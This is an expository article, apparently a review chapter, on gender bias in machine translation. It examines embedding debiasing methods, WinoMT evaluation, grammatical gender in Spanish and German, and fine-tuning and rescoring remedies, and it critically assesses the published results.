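A model that gets the gender of "friend" right can still get the gender of the occupation wrong. For a woman who works as a refrigeration mechanic, the reference translation has "mi amiga" and "mecánica de refrigeración". Eight of the ten models produced "mi amiga", but seven of these followed it with the masculine "mecánico". The other two had "mi amigo" and "mecánico". Only the model with GN-GloVe in both positions got both words right. It was also the only one to produce "operadora" for a female mine shuttle car operator, where the others had "operador", the untranslated "operator" or, once, the meaningless "mine de minas".

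The model that did best on occupations gave "friend" the correct gender in sentences about Mary only 56.4% of the time, while hard debiasing in both positions had an almost perfect score for "friend" but still produced "mecánico". Escudé Font and Costa-jussà say that GN-GloVe in both positions was more accurate on occupations in general, especially technical ones such as "criminal investigator" and "heating mechanic", but they give no percentages. A fair percentage would have to leave out words like "contable" (accounting clerk), which have the same form for women and men.

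Models that used ordinary GloVe also produced "mecánico", even though ordinary GloVe deletes nothing. The difference in results is therefore hard to explain by how the two debiasing methods treat gender, which GN-GloVe keeps in a reserved coordinate and hard debiasing deletes from every word not on the list.

One of the examples also appears to contradict the main table. The model with hard-debiased vectors in the encoder translates the refrigeration mechanic as the masculine "mi amigo", although the table gives that model 100.0% for "her". With about a thousand sentences, even one error should have reduced the score to 99.9%, so either the example or the percentage must be wrong.

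### How training can bring gender back

The biggest difficulty in interpreting the experiment is that training changed the debiased vectors. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà used them only as starting values and let training update them along with the rest of the network. Prost and colleagues, by contrast, kept the vectors fixed in the biography experiment.

Training reduces a loss L, which is high when the model gives the words of the reference translation a low probability. In the simplest form of training, each step changes a word's vector e to

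new e = e − η ∇L

where ∇L, the gradient, is the direction in which changing e would raise the loss fastest, and η is a small step size. Taking the dot product with the gender direction g shows what happens to the word's lean:

new e · g = e · g − η (∇L · g)

Neutralizing a word's embedding e sets its component along the gender direction g, e · g, to zero. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes that component to −η (∇L · g), where L is the translation loss. It stays at zero only if the gradient is at right angles to g. Nothing in the translation loss requires this, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained GN-GloVe with a penalty that pulled the gender component of neutral words back towards zero.

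In the invented three-coordinate example, "nurse" had a lean of 0.36 before neutralizing and 0 afterwards. If the gradient's first coordinate is −0.2 and η is 0.1, the first step gives "nurse" a lean of 0.02, and eighteen such steps restore the original 0.36. This shows that relearning is possible, but whether real gradients point this way depends on the data. If the training text mostly translates "nurse" as the feminine "enfermera", a female lean may help to predict that word, and training will then tend to restore it. If the lean doesn't help, it may stay small.

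### Has anyone measured it?

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà do not report measuring their vectors after training, so the question is open for their translation models. The closest evidence comes from coreference resolution. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) used a system that starts from word2vec vectors and updates them during training. They applied hard debiasing before training, after it, or both. They measured bias as the difference between the system's scores for linking an occupation to "he" and to "she" in otherwise identical sentences, averaged over occupations.

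| When they debiased the vectors | Bias | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.95 | 69.10 |
| Before training | 2.50 | 68.82 |
| After training | 0.90 | 66.04 |
| Before and after | 1.38 | 66.54 |

Debiasing before training reduced the bias by only 15%. A second round after training reduced it further, from 2.50 to 1.38. Lu and colleagues argue that the system must have relearned the bias, because the second round would have had nothing to remove if the vectors had stayed neutral. This is good evidence that training changed the vectors in a way that matters for gender. It doesn't show how much of the original bias returned to the vectors, because they measured only the system's output. The second round also equalizes pairs like "she" and "he" again, which may account for part of the drop.

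In another coreference system, which keeps its vectors fixed, debiasing before training reduced the bias by 32%. That is what one would expect if updating the vectors undoes some of the debiasing, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

*The Birth of Bias* (Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) measured word vectors during training, in a small language model trained three times on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. The average gender lean of 54 occupations rose steadily, fastest in the first half of the first pass through the text, and levelled off only in the last 20 of 40 passes. The paper measured the lean with a dot product rather than a cosine, so some of the rise may simply reflect longer vectors. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the text, acquired its female lean earlier than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times. The vectors started out random rather than debiased,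 and the model predicted words rather than translating them. Still, ordinary training on text was enough to produce a gender lean. The English half of the translation corpus has 428 million words, so a lean has far more opportunity to develop there.

One remedy is to freeze the vectors during training. *FineDeb* (2023) does something similar with a language model, freezing the debiased part and training only the layer that turns its output into word predictions, though it acknowledges that this training may reintroduce some bias. Freezing the vectors can't prevent a translation model's other layers from learning the stereotype, because the debiased vectors for "nurse" and "captain" still differ. Lu and colleagues observed something like this in the coreference system with fixed vectors, where gender bias grew as the loss fell during training.

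## What happens when a finished translation model's embeddings are debiased?

Debiasing a translation model's embeddings after training gives the model no chance to relearn the stereotype. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* tested this in 2024 with hard debiasing, INLP and LEACE, using sentences that contradict occupational stereotypes. Averaged over translation from English into German, Hebrew and Russian, hard debiasing at its best setting raised gender accuracy from 48.1% to 49.6%, and LEACE at its best setting raised it to 53.8%. Even with these small gains, accuracy stayed close to the roughly 50% expected from choosing the gender at random. INLP and LEACE lowered accuracy by almost five points when applied to a different part of the model.

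### The WinoMT test

The study measured gender accuracy with WinoMT, a test set that Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. It consists of 3,888 English sentences, 720 from a coreference test called Winogender and the rest from WinoBias. Each sentence mentions two people and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should use "la doctora". There are about as many male pronouns as female ones, and 240 sentences have a neutral pronoun.

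Scoring needs no reference translation. One program finds the translation of "doctor", and another determines its gender from its form or its article. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which this gender matches the pronoun's. Two other measures are the difference in F1 score between men and women and the difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems and two academic ones, in up to eight languages. The table shows two of the commercial systems in four of the languages.

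| | Google: accuracy | Men vs women | Stereotype gap | Microsoft: accuracy | Men vs women | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 | 47.3% | 36.8 | 23.2 |
| German | 59.4% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 | 48.1% | 14.9 | 32.9 |
| Russian | 37.7% | 36.8 | 11.4 | 36.8% | 42.1 | 8.5 |

Every system did better on stereotypical sentences in every language, but no single measure is enough to judge a system. Microsoft's German translations had the highest accuracy in the study and were equally accurate for men and women overall, yet they had one of the larger stereotype gaps. In Russian, the stereotype gap was small, but the accuracy gap between men and women was very large. A system that translates nearly everyone as masculine will produce this pattern, because it gets female nurses wrong as well as female doctors.

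The automatic scoring is fairly reliable. Native speakers checked 100 translations for each system and language, and agreed with the program on 87% of their annotations, compared with 90% agreement among themselves. Some errors occur because the written form of a word doesn't always show gender. The Hebrew words for a male and a female baker are spelled the same, for example, and the French article "l'" is used for both genders.

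### Editing OPUS-MT

The 2024 study used OPUS-MT, a set of freely available translation models trained on public collections of translated text. The researchers changed only the models' stored vectors, then translated WinoMT's 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences, which make up half of the WinoBias part. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) gives an example from this set: "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because he was helpful." The stereotypical version has "she".

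To find a gender direction in the target languages, the researchers had a native speaker of each language translate the ten defining pairs from the 2016 paper. Where a pair didn't suit the language, as with "Mary" and "John", the speaker replaced it with a local equivalent. Three native speakers per language translated the list of occupations.

### Which table to edit

The researchers debiased OPUS-MT's three sets of embeddings separately: those for English tokens at the encoder input, and those for target-language tokens at the decoder's input and output. They also tried every combination of the three, which did not change their conclusions. Without debiasing, the average accuracy over the three languages was 48.1%. The table gives the averages after each edit.

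| Method | Encoder input | Decoder input | Decoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 49.6% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| INLP | 43.2% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| LEACE | 43.4% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

Hard debiasing helped only at the encoder input, where it corrected a net total of about 24 of 1,584 sentences. LEACE corrected a net 90 sentences in the decoder but did about as much harm in the encoder as INLP.

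It makes sense that hard debiasing would suit the encoder, because its occupation words are English ones like "nurse", which have no gender by definition. The decoder's tokens are German, Hebrew or Russian. In German, "Arzt" is a male doctor and "Ärztin" a female one, so treating both as neutral removes part of a distinction the model needs.

The arithmetic at the output shows why such an edit can still help or harm. The decoder scores a token by the dot product of its internal state h with the token's vector. If a is the vector for "Ärztin" and b the vector for "Arzt", the preference for the feminine word is

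h · (a − b)

and projecting the gender direction g out of both vectors changes it to

h · (a − b) − (h · g) ((a − b) · g)

Suppose "Ärztin" leans 0.8 further towards the female side than "Arzt", and the state leans 0.5 towards the male side. The subtracted term is then −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4, so the edit raises the score of "Ärztin" by 0.4 relative to "Arzt". The projection makes the same change whether the state leaned male because doctors are stereotypically men, in which case the change helps, or because the sentence said "he", in which case it does damage.

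All three methods also affected general translation quality, which the researchers measured with BLEU on news texts and, for Hebrew, on TED talks. Hard debiasing and LEACE lowered the scores slightly. With INLP, larger gains in gender accuracy came with larger losses in BLEU, which fits the earlier evidence that INLP removes more from the vectors than necessary.

The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether their results could be due to chance. The test looks only at sentences that one version of the model gets right and the other gets wrong. The differences were significant for hard debiasing (p = 0.0000003) and INLP (p = 0.00001). There is no separate test for LEACE, although it had the largest gain. Of the three tables, the encoder table had the smallest p-value for all edits combined, but that figure pools hard debiasing, which raised accuracy there, with INLP, which lowered it.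 It is therefore evidence that the edits had an effect, but not that they helped.

### Is hard debiasing non-linear?

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* explains the pattern by arguing that INLP and LEACE work best at the end of the decoder, after all the non-linear layers, because they are linear. By contrast, it says hard debiasing has "a non-linear PCA component" (PCA is principal component analysis).

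This is doubtful, because principal component analysis only chooses the direction g. The subtraction that follows, w − (w · g) g, is linear. Doubling a vector doubles the result, and adding two vectors adds their results. INLP repeats this subtraction with other directions.

Some steps in hard debiasing aren't linear. It rescales each neutralized vector to length 1, so doubling a vector beforehand doesn't change the result, and the equalize step contains a square root. The method also uses a word list to choose which vectors to change. But none of these steps explains why the method would work at the beginning of the encoder and not in the decoder.

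The results do not fit the explanation either. LEACE scored 53.8% at both the decoder input and the decoder output, even though the input comes before all of the decoder's non-linear layers. INLP's two decoder scores differ by only 0.7 points. The results instead divide between the encoder and the decoder, and so between English words and words in the target language. The methods also use different data. Hard debiasing finds its direction from ten word pairs, while the other two methods use large groups of labelled words. Either difference could matter, but the study did not vary them separately.

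Such an edit can also be made outside the embedding table. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) adapts LEACE to change the weights of a model's feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector between the attention steps.

### Words and tokens

Hard debiasing was designed for embeddings in which every word has its own vector. A translation model stores vectors for tokens, and a tokenizer may split a less common word into several tokens. If it splits "doctor" into "doc" and "tor", the model has no vector for "doctor" to neutralize. Changing the vector for "tor" would also affect every other word that uses that token.

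The researchers tried three ways of choosing what to edit, which were all tokens in the vocabulary, all tokens in the listed occupations, or only the occupations that are a single token. Editing all tokens garbled the translations so badly that the researchers left this option out of their comparison. The paper doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that the other layers had learned to work with the original vectors, and this option changed every vector at once.

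The next table shows the best result for each of the other two options, from any embedding table and with either hard debiasing or INLP. It does not include LEACE.

| Edited tokens | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% |
| All tokens of the occupations | 60.9% | 48.3% | 41.0% |
| Single-token occupations only | 61.9% | 48.4% | 41.2% |

Editing fewer vectors worked slightly better in all three languages. The researchers take this as a hint that pieces of words don't carry the same gender information as whole words. The evidence is thin, since the advantage is about 16 sentences in German, 3 in Russian and 2 in Hebrew. Picking the best of several settings on the test sentences themselves also tends to exaggerate every result except the one without debiasing.

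(The published figures don't agree perfectly. The text gives the gain for German as 3.7 points where the table has 4.2, and the best results for single-token occupations average 50.5%, slightly less than the 50.7% reported for INLP alone at the decoder output. Differences of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little.)

How a tokenizer splits an occupation word also depends on the word's gender. Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* that feminine forms tend to be split into more tokens than masculine ones in German, Spanish and Hebrew. Some feminine forms are longer, but feminine forms are also rarer in the training text, and tokenizers split rare words more. An edit restricted to single-token words will therefore reach more masculine forms than feminine ones when applied in the decoder.

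Splitting a word into several tokens does not seem to be a major cause of errors in itself. Eluz and colleagues found that words with more tokens had lower accuracy, but once they controlled for word frequency, the number of tokens made no significant difference (p = 0.78 for German, 0.62 for Spanish and 0.39 for Hebrew). So single-token occupations may respond better to debiasing because they are common words whose vectors have had more training, rather than because they are whole.

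### Why Russian hardly changed

The best edit improved accuracy by 4.2 points in German and 2.8 in Hebrew, but only 0.2 in Russian. The 2024 study suggests that Russian's gain was small because the language has many word forms. With so many forms, only 59% of Russian occupations are single tokens, compared with 65% in Hebrew and 83% in German, so there are fewer vectors to edit.

This explanation fits the order of the three languages but not the size of the differences between them. Hebrew's share of single tokens is much closer to Russian's than to German's, yet its gain was well over ten times Russian's. The number of Russian word forms should also matter mainly in the decoder, but hard debiasing worked in the encoder, where the occupations are English words.

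Russian usage probably plays a part. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, point out that Russian speakers often use a masculine noun for a woman's occupation. "Vrach" (doctor) is masculine, and the feminine "vrachikha" is considered rude. A good translation can therefore say "vrach" for a woman and show her gender in the verb, but WinoMT uses the noun to determine gender, so it counts this as an error. No change to the embeddings is likely to correct such cases.

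Staliūnaitė and colleagues also repeated the most successful version of hard debiasing, which is applied to single-token occupations in the encoder, on OPUS-MT models for four languages. Accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences changed by +0.85 points in Spanish, +1.55 in French, +0.11 in Russian and −0.05 in Ukrainian. So the German result is not typical, and the edit does next to nothing in Ukrainian as well as Russian.

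### Reading the Hebrew translations

Because automatic scoring makes mistakes, the researchers read the Hebrew translations themselves for one setting, hard debiasing of single-token occupations in the encoder. They chose this setting because it changed the most translations, but only 184 of the 1,584 differed from the originals.

Of these 184, about 59 (32%) corrected the gender of the person the pronoun refers to, which is 4% of the test set. About 6 (3%) went from right to wrong. The net gain is about 53 sentences, or 3.4 points, which is close to the automatic result for Hebrew and suggests that the small improvement is real. But the original model had the gender wrong in about 860 sentences by the automatic score, so the edit corrected roughly 7% of its errors.

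In the remaining 65% of changed translations, the edit did not affect that person's gender, and sometimes it changed the other person's instead. In "The salesperson talked to the auditor because she was worried about the audit", the salesperson's gender stayed the same and the auditor's changed from male to female. The researchers rightly don't count this as a mistake, because the English sentence doesn't give the auditor's gender. But it suggests that the edit can make feminine forms more likely without the model resolving whom "she" refers to.

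Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) warn in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* that a system can score highly on WinoMT by giving both people the gender of the pronoun. After they trained a German system further on simple sentences about one person, its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 82.3%, but the share of sentences in which the *other* person also had the pronoun's gender rose by 27.4 points. The 2024 study doesn't report that share for its edited models.

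### Higher accuracy without less bias

An anti-stereotypical test set can't measure bias by itself, because bias is the difference between how a system treats stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Suppose a system translates 70% of stereotypical sentences and 48% of anti-stereotypical ones correctly. An edit that brings both to 54% makes the system less biased but also less accurate overall. An edit that brings them to 76% and 54% makes it more accurate but leaves it just as biased. The 2024 study reports only the anti-stereotypical figures, so either could have happened.

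The level of accuracy is also hard to interpret. About half of the anti-stereotypical sentences are about men, so a system that made every occupation masculine would score around 50%. This is higher than the unedited OPUS-MT models scored in Hebrew and Russian. In practice the system would score somewhat less, because a translation counts as wrong when the program can't detect a gender. Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues (2023) similarly point out in *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* that assigning gender at random would be unbiased but would show very little ability to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

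Separate accuracy figures for men and women would help, because an edit could raise the average by making feminine forms more common everywhere, while somewhat lowering accuracy for men. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) report separate figures in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* for an unedited OPUS-MT model translating into Italian. Its accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences was 34.2% overall, with 59.1% for men and 9.2% for women.

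Staliūnaitė and colleagues found something similar in Ukrainian. They sampled 128 translations of "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair". Hard debiasing increased the number that correctly made the mechanic feminine from 72 to all 128. But when the sentence used "they" instead of "she", which leaves the mechanic's gender open, debiasing increased the number of feminine translations from 0 to 128, so it had replaced a masculine default for this word with a feminine one.

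Debiasing can also improve one measure of bias while worsening another. Eluz and colleagues retrained only the embeddings of OPUS-MT on equal numbers of sentences of the form "He is the…" and "She is the…", and added the occupations to the vocabulary as whole words. In German, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 67.8% and the gap between men and women fell from 9.6 to 1.1 points, but the stereotype gap grew from 12.5 to 21.7.

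The 2024 result may also not extend to other words. The researchers edited the embeddings of the occupations listed in WinoBias and tested the model on WinoBias sentences, so the test covers the same words they changed. Even for these words, the encoder's unretrained layers can still use the bias that hard debiasing leaves in the vectors.

A stricter measure is how often a model gets both versions of a sentence right when only the pronoun differs. A model that always chooses the same gender scores zero. Manna and colleagues found that the unedited Italian model got both versions right in 6.1% of pairs.

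## Where does a translation model get a person's gender, and what corrects its errors?

An English sentence often states a person's gender only in a pronoun, but a Spanish or German translation has to mark it on the noun. Translation models frequently use the masculine form regardless of the pronoun. Training a finished model a little further on 388 gender-balanced sentences seems to correct many more of these errors than editing its embeddings does. In one experiment, this training raised accuracy in German from 60.1% to 78.3%. But many sentences don't state a gender at all, so no single gendered translation of them is correct. A method that helps when the gender is stated can leave the translations of these sentences unchanged or make them worse.

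### Stated and open gender

*Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) gives an example of each case. In "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", a human translator would take "she" to be the doctor and write "die Ärztin" in German. "The doctor had been busy" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but German still requires either "die Ärztin" or "der Arzt". Deleting all information about gender would do no harm in the second sentence, but in the first it would remove the only reason to choose "die Ärztin" over "der Arzt".

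A noun with the wrong gender can cause further errors. Their German system translated "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty" with the masculine "den Entwickler", and then translated "she" as "er" (he). The model generates text from left to right, so it had already chosen the masculine noun when it reached the pronoun.

*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) sets out rules for labelling gender by hand in English and Italian text. Annotators label English words for people as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and label Italian words only if their form shows a gender. "I am a nurse" is ambiguous in English, but the Italian translation must use either the feminine "un'infermiera" or the masculine "un infermiere". Names usually count as ambiguous, because they vary between cultures and may not match the pronouns a person uses. By this rule, the sentences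 about "Mary" that Escudé Font and Costa-jussà used in their translation test don't state a gender.

If the source states a gender, a good translation uses it. Researchers agree less about what to do when it doesn't. Saunders and Byrne expect a masculine noun by convention, and Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, score masculine translations of such sentences as correct because the masculine is the default in Ukrainian. Rescigno and colleagues don't accept the masculine as neutral. Staliūnaitė and colleagues argue that a model should ask for clarification or offer several translations. Following the masculine convention means that women have to correct translations that men can use as they are.

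### Why Spanish needs two gender directions

In a language with grammatical gender, every noun belongs to a class, and articles and adjectives change to match it. The number of classes ranges from two to dozens, depending on the language. "Agua" (water) is feminine in Spanish, although water has no sex. Nouns for people usually match the person's gender, so a good nurse is "la buena enfermera" if she is a woman and "el buen enfermero" if he is a man.

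Hard debiasing treats any gender lean in an occupation word as bias, but the Spanish word "enfermera" means a *female* nurse and should lean female. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) therefore separated the gender of people from the grammatical gender of nouns.

They computed one direction, p, from pairs such as "mujer" and "hombre" (woman and man), as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for English. For grammatical gender, they took about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups. This direction, q, predicted the class of nouns it had not been fitted to with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French. The two directions overlapped, with a cosine of 0.389, so the researchers subtracted the overlap:

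semantic direction = p − (p · q) q

Since 0.389² is 0.15, this removes about 15% of the squared length of p. The rest is a gender direction at right angles to grammatical gender.

Along this semantic direction, most of the plotted Spanish nouns for things lay close to zero, as they should. The masculine and feminine forms of each occupation lay on opposite sides, with the masculine form closer to zero, the neutral point. The same imbalance appeared when the researchers placed Spanish and English vectors in a common space, where "lawyer" was closer to "abogado" than to "abogada".

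Zhou and colleagues treat this asymmetry as the bias and correct it by moving both forms the same distance in the same direction. In an invented example, "enfermero" is at −0.2 and "enfermera" at 0.4. Moving each by −0.1 puts them at −0.3 and 0.3. They are now symmetrical around zero and still 0.6 apart, whereas neutralizing would have put both at zero. For nouns like "agua", the method removes the semantic component.

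It worked best when the English vectors were also hard-debiased before the two languages were aligned. The researchers tested this with analogies such as "good is to doctor as buena is to what?", where the correct answer is "doctora" because "buena" is feminine. Each analogy scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5, and the scores are then averaged.

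| Vectors | Spanish: feminine | Masculine | Gap | French: feminine | Masculine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.207 | 0.694 | 0.487 | 0.166 | 0.655 | 0.489 |
| Shifted | 0.251 | 0.677 | 0.426 | 0.210 | 0.631 | 0.421 |
| English debiased first | 0.292 | 0.678 | 0.386 | 0.268 | 0.661 | 0.393 |
| Both | 0.345 | 0.640 | 0.295 | 0.313 | 0.639 | 0.327 |

The two steps together closed about 40% of the gap in Spanish and a third of it in French, mostly by improving the feminine answers. Debiasing English helped more than shifting did, which suggests that much of the imbalance came from the English words. A version of WEAT showed a much larger improvement, with the difference between masculine and feminine forms falling from 3.69 to 0.31 in Spanish. But the shift is designed to make the two forms symmetrical, so the analogies are better evidence. Word similarity scores hardly changed.

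Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test can't show what bias remains after debiasing in Spanish, because "enfermera" and "abogada" are both feminine nouns and should group together. Zhou and colleagues left tests on translation systems to future work. Even with perfectly symmetrical vectors for "doctor" and "doctora", a decoder would need information from the sentence to choose between them.

### How gender gets from the pronoun to the noun

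The encoder can combine the vector for "doctor" with a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence. Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020, *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*) measured how much gender information the encoder's output contains by training a classifier to predict the person's gender from the output vector for the occupation, or for "the". Since "the" is the same word in every sentence, any gender information in its vector must come from the context. They trained the classifier on 1,000 sentences from WinoMT, the test set of occupations and pronouns, and tested it on the other 2,888.

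Researchers used the same training data to compare two designs for a multilingual system, one in which all languages share an encoder and a decoder and one in which each language has its own. The separate encoders produced vectors with more information about gender, and the systems that used them translated gender more accurately into German, Spanish and French. The figures below are for training data that included Russian.

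| Target language | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| German | 51.7% | 65.5% |
| Spanish | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| French | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| Russian | 35.4% | 32.1% |

A system that made everyone masculine would score about 47%, and the shared system did slightly worse than that in Spanish and French. Results from a handful of systems can't prove that information in the encoder causes better translations, and the Russian results show the opposite pattern. But the result shows why it matters where in a model gender is measured. Gender in the stored vector for "doctor" is a stereotype, but the decoder may need the gender information in the encoder's output for a sentence with "she".

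The 2020 paper gives the shared design's narrower attention, which draws on fewer source words, as another cause. This explanation is less convincing, because the most concentrated attention in the decoder's second layer belonged to a model trained only on English and German, which was 64.1% accurate. That model's attention concentrated on "the", whose vector contained a lot of gender information. Narrow attention therefore does no harm if it falls on a word whose vector contains the gender information.

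#### Instruction-tuned models

In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) studied Flan-T5-XXL and mT0-XXL, two models trained to follow written instructions, including requests to translate. Both defaulted strongly to the masculine. In Spanish, mT0 got the gender right for 86.0% of men in stereotypically female occupations, but for only 11.5% of women in stereotypically male occupations and 36.6% of women in stereotypically female ones. A model that relied only on stereotypes would have done well on this last group, so most of the errors must come from a general preference for masculine forms.

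The researchers then used integrated gradients, a method based on how strongly the output responds to changes in the input, to estimate how much each English word contributed to the choice of the translated noun. They report that the pronoun contributed about 14% less when the models mistranslated a woman's occupation than when they translated it correctly, and that there was no such pattern for men. This would fit a model that needs "she" to override a masculine default but can translate men's occupations correctly without using "he". However, the table's caption defines the minus sign the opposite way, which would reverse the finding. The program also located the translated occupation in only 39% to 70% of sentences, depending on the model and language. The accuracy figures are therefore stronger evidence for the masculine default than the contribution estimates are.

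#### Prior Bias

Manna and colleagues measured the default directly in three decoder-only models, which have no separate encoder. A single network reads the request and the English sentence, then continues with the translation. The models were Llama 2, TowerBase (Llama 2 trained further on multilingual text and translations), and TowerInstruct (TowerBase instruction-tuned on translation tasks). Each has 7 billion parameters, and the target language was Italian.

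The researchers replaced "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they" so that nothing in the sentence indicated the person's gender. They measured Prior Bias, the share of masculine and feminine nouns among translations where a program could detect a gender. They also used their stricter measure, the share of sentences that a model gets right with both "he" and "she".

| Model | Women correct | Men correct | Both versions correct | Masculine with "they" |
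|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.3% | 80.8% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 22.6% | 78.4% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 52.0% | 72.9% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Further training on translations didn't help, but instruction tuning more than doubled accuracy for women. The tuning also lowered accuracy for men by 5.5 points, so part of the gain came from writing feminine forms more often. That can't explain the whole gain, because a model gets both the masculine and feminine versions of a sentence right only by responding to the pronoun. Still, mBART, an older encoder-decoder model, did slightly better at getting both versions right, with 38.5%.

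Llama 2 and TowerBase mainly switched gender for occupations that people associate with women. Neither produced "la meccanica" for a female mechanic. The sentence pairs that TowerInstruct got right were split almost equally between stereotypically female and male occupations.

The attention patterns suggest that detecting the pronoun is not enough. In one part of the network, attention from the translated noun to "she" rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, though TowerBase translated no better. It was only slightly higher in TowerInstruct, at 0.19. So TowerBase seems to detect the pronoun more strongly without using it to choose the noun. Manna and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational and that it isn't clear which aspect of instruction tuning made the difference.

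Prior Bias can also miss stereotypes, because it measures only the overall preference for one gender. A model that made every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man could still score a balanced 50%. Finding the stereotypes would require looking at each occupation separately.

### Further training on 388 sentences

If the main problem is that a model doesn't use the pronoun, it makes sense to train it on sentences where the pronoun determines the gender of the translated noun. Saunders and Byrne did this with the pattern "The [profession] finished [his/her] work". They combined 194 professions with the two pronouns to make 388 sentences, which they translated into German, Spanish and Hebrew. Ordinary training can bring stereotypes back into debiased embeddings, but training on these sentences works against stereotypes because "his" and "her" occur equally often with every profession.

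This took minutes on one graphics processor. For comparison, the researchers tried the more obvious approach of swapping gendered words in the original training text. They couldn't easily swap the gender in the translations, so they had the original model translate the swapped English sentences, which introduced that model's errors into the new training data. The table gives accuracy on WinoMT, followed by the BLEU score for general translation quality.

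| Version | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1%, 42.7 | 49.6%, 27.8 | 51.3%, 23.8 |
| Gender-swapped text added | 64.0%, 42.5 | 52.8%, 27.7 | 48.3%, 23.8 |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3%, 40.8 | 68.6%, 26.7 | 65.7%, 22.9 |
| 388 sentences, trained to the end | 85.3%, 36.5 | 72.4%, 25.3 | 72.6%, 22.5 |
| 388 sentences, with a penalty on changes | 74.2%, 42.2 | 67.8%, 27.2 | 65.2%, 23.3 |
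| Original output, rescored | 81.7%, 42.5 | 68.4%, 27.7 | 63.8%, 23.6 |

Stopping training early raised accuracy by 14 to 19 points, while hard debiasing of finished OPUS-MT models raised it by 1.5 points on average. The two experiments used different models, and the OPUS-MT figure covers only anti-stereotypical sentences, but the gap is so large that these differences probably don't explain it.

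The model also learned more than a list of feminine nouns, because its accuracy improved on words outside the training sentences. When the researchers removed every profession that occurs in WinoMT and replaced them with sentences like "The tall woman finished her work", accuracy still rose to 71.2% in German, 64.1% in Spanish and 56.5% in Hebrew.

#### Keeping the rest of the translation

The side effect is forgetting. A model that trains long enough on 388 nearly identical sentences gets worse at translating everything else, and the German system lost more than six BLEU points. Saunders and Byrne tried two ways of preventing this. One, called elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training loss L:

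new loss = L + λ × sum of Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)² over all parameters j

Here θⱼ is the current value of a parameter and θⱼ⁰ is its value before the extra training. Fⱼ estimates how much the original translations depend on that parameter, so changes to important parameters are penalized more than changes to unimportant ones. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty limited the drop in BLEU to about half a point, but it also made the gain in accuracy somewhat smaller.

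The other is rescoring, which uses both models. The original model produces a translation, such as one containing "der Arzt". A program then lists every version that differs only in the gender of its words, including the one with "die Ärztin", and the retrained model picks the most probable. Since the retrained model can't change anything else, its poorer general translations don't matter. In German, rescoring kept 85% of the gain in accuracy and lost only 0.2 BLEU points. In Hebrew it kept only 58% of the gain, probably because the original Hebrew model was weak and rescoring can only correct a noun that the first translation contains in some form.

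Rescoring works even without access to the original model. The researchers applied it to the commercial translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected. Accuracy in German rose from 59.4% to 80.0% for Google and from 74.1% to 82.0% for Microsoft. Microsoft's gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank from 30.2 to 4.0 points.

The training sentences each mention only one person, so a model can't learn from them how to work out which of two people "she" refers to. Some of the gain in these figures probably comes from giving both people the pronoun's gender, a problem that Saunders, Sallis and Byrne later measured.

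### Examples in the prompt

Instruction-following models can learn from examples in the prompt, without further training. Attanasio and colleagues chose four WinoMT sentences in which Flan-T5 had made little use of the pronoun, translated them by hand, and put the sentences and their translations before each new sentence. In Spanish, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 72.2%, compared with 68.9% for four randomly chosen sentences. In German, it rose from 67.5% to 69.8%, while random examples made no difference.

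The advantage over random examples is probably smaller than it looks. The examples also mention a second person whose gender is unspecified, and the researchers made that person feminine, masculine or either at random. They report the best of these three versions for their own method, but only the random version for the comparison. The results also varied by occupation. In Spanish, the gap between men and women narrowed for appraisers and therapists but widened for veterinarians and farmers.

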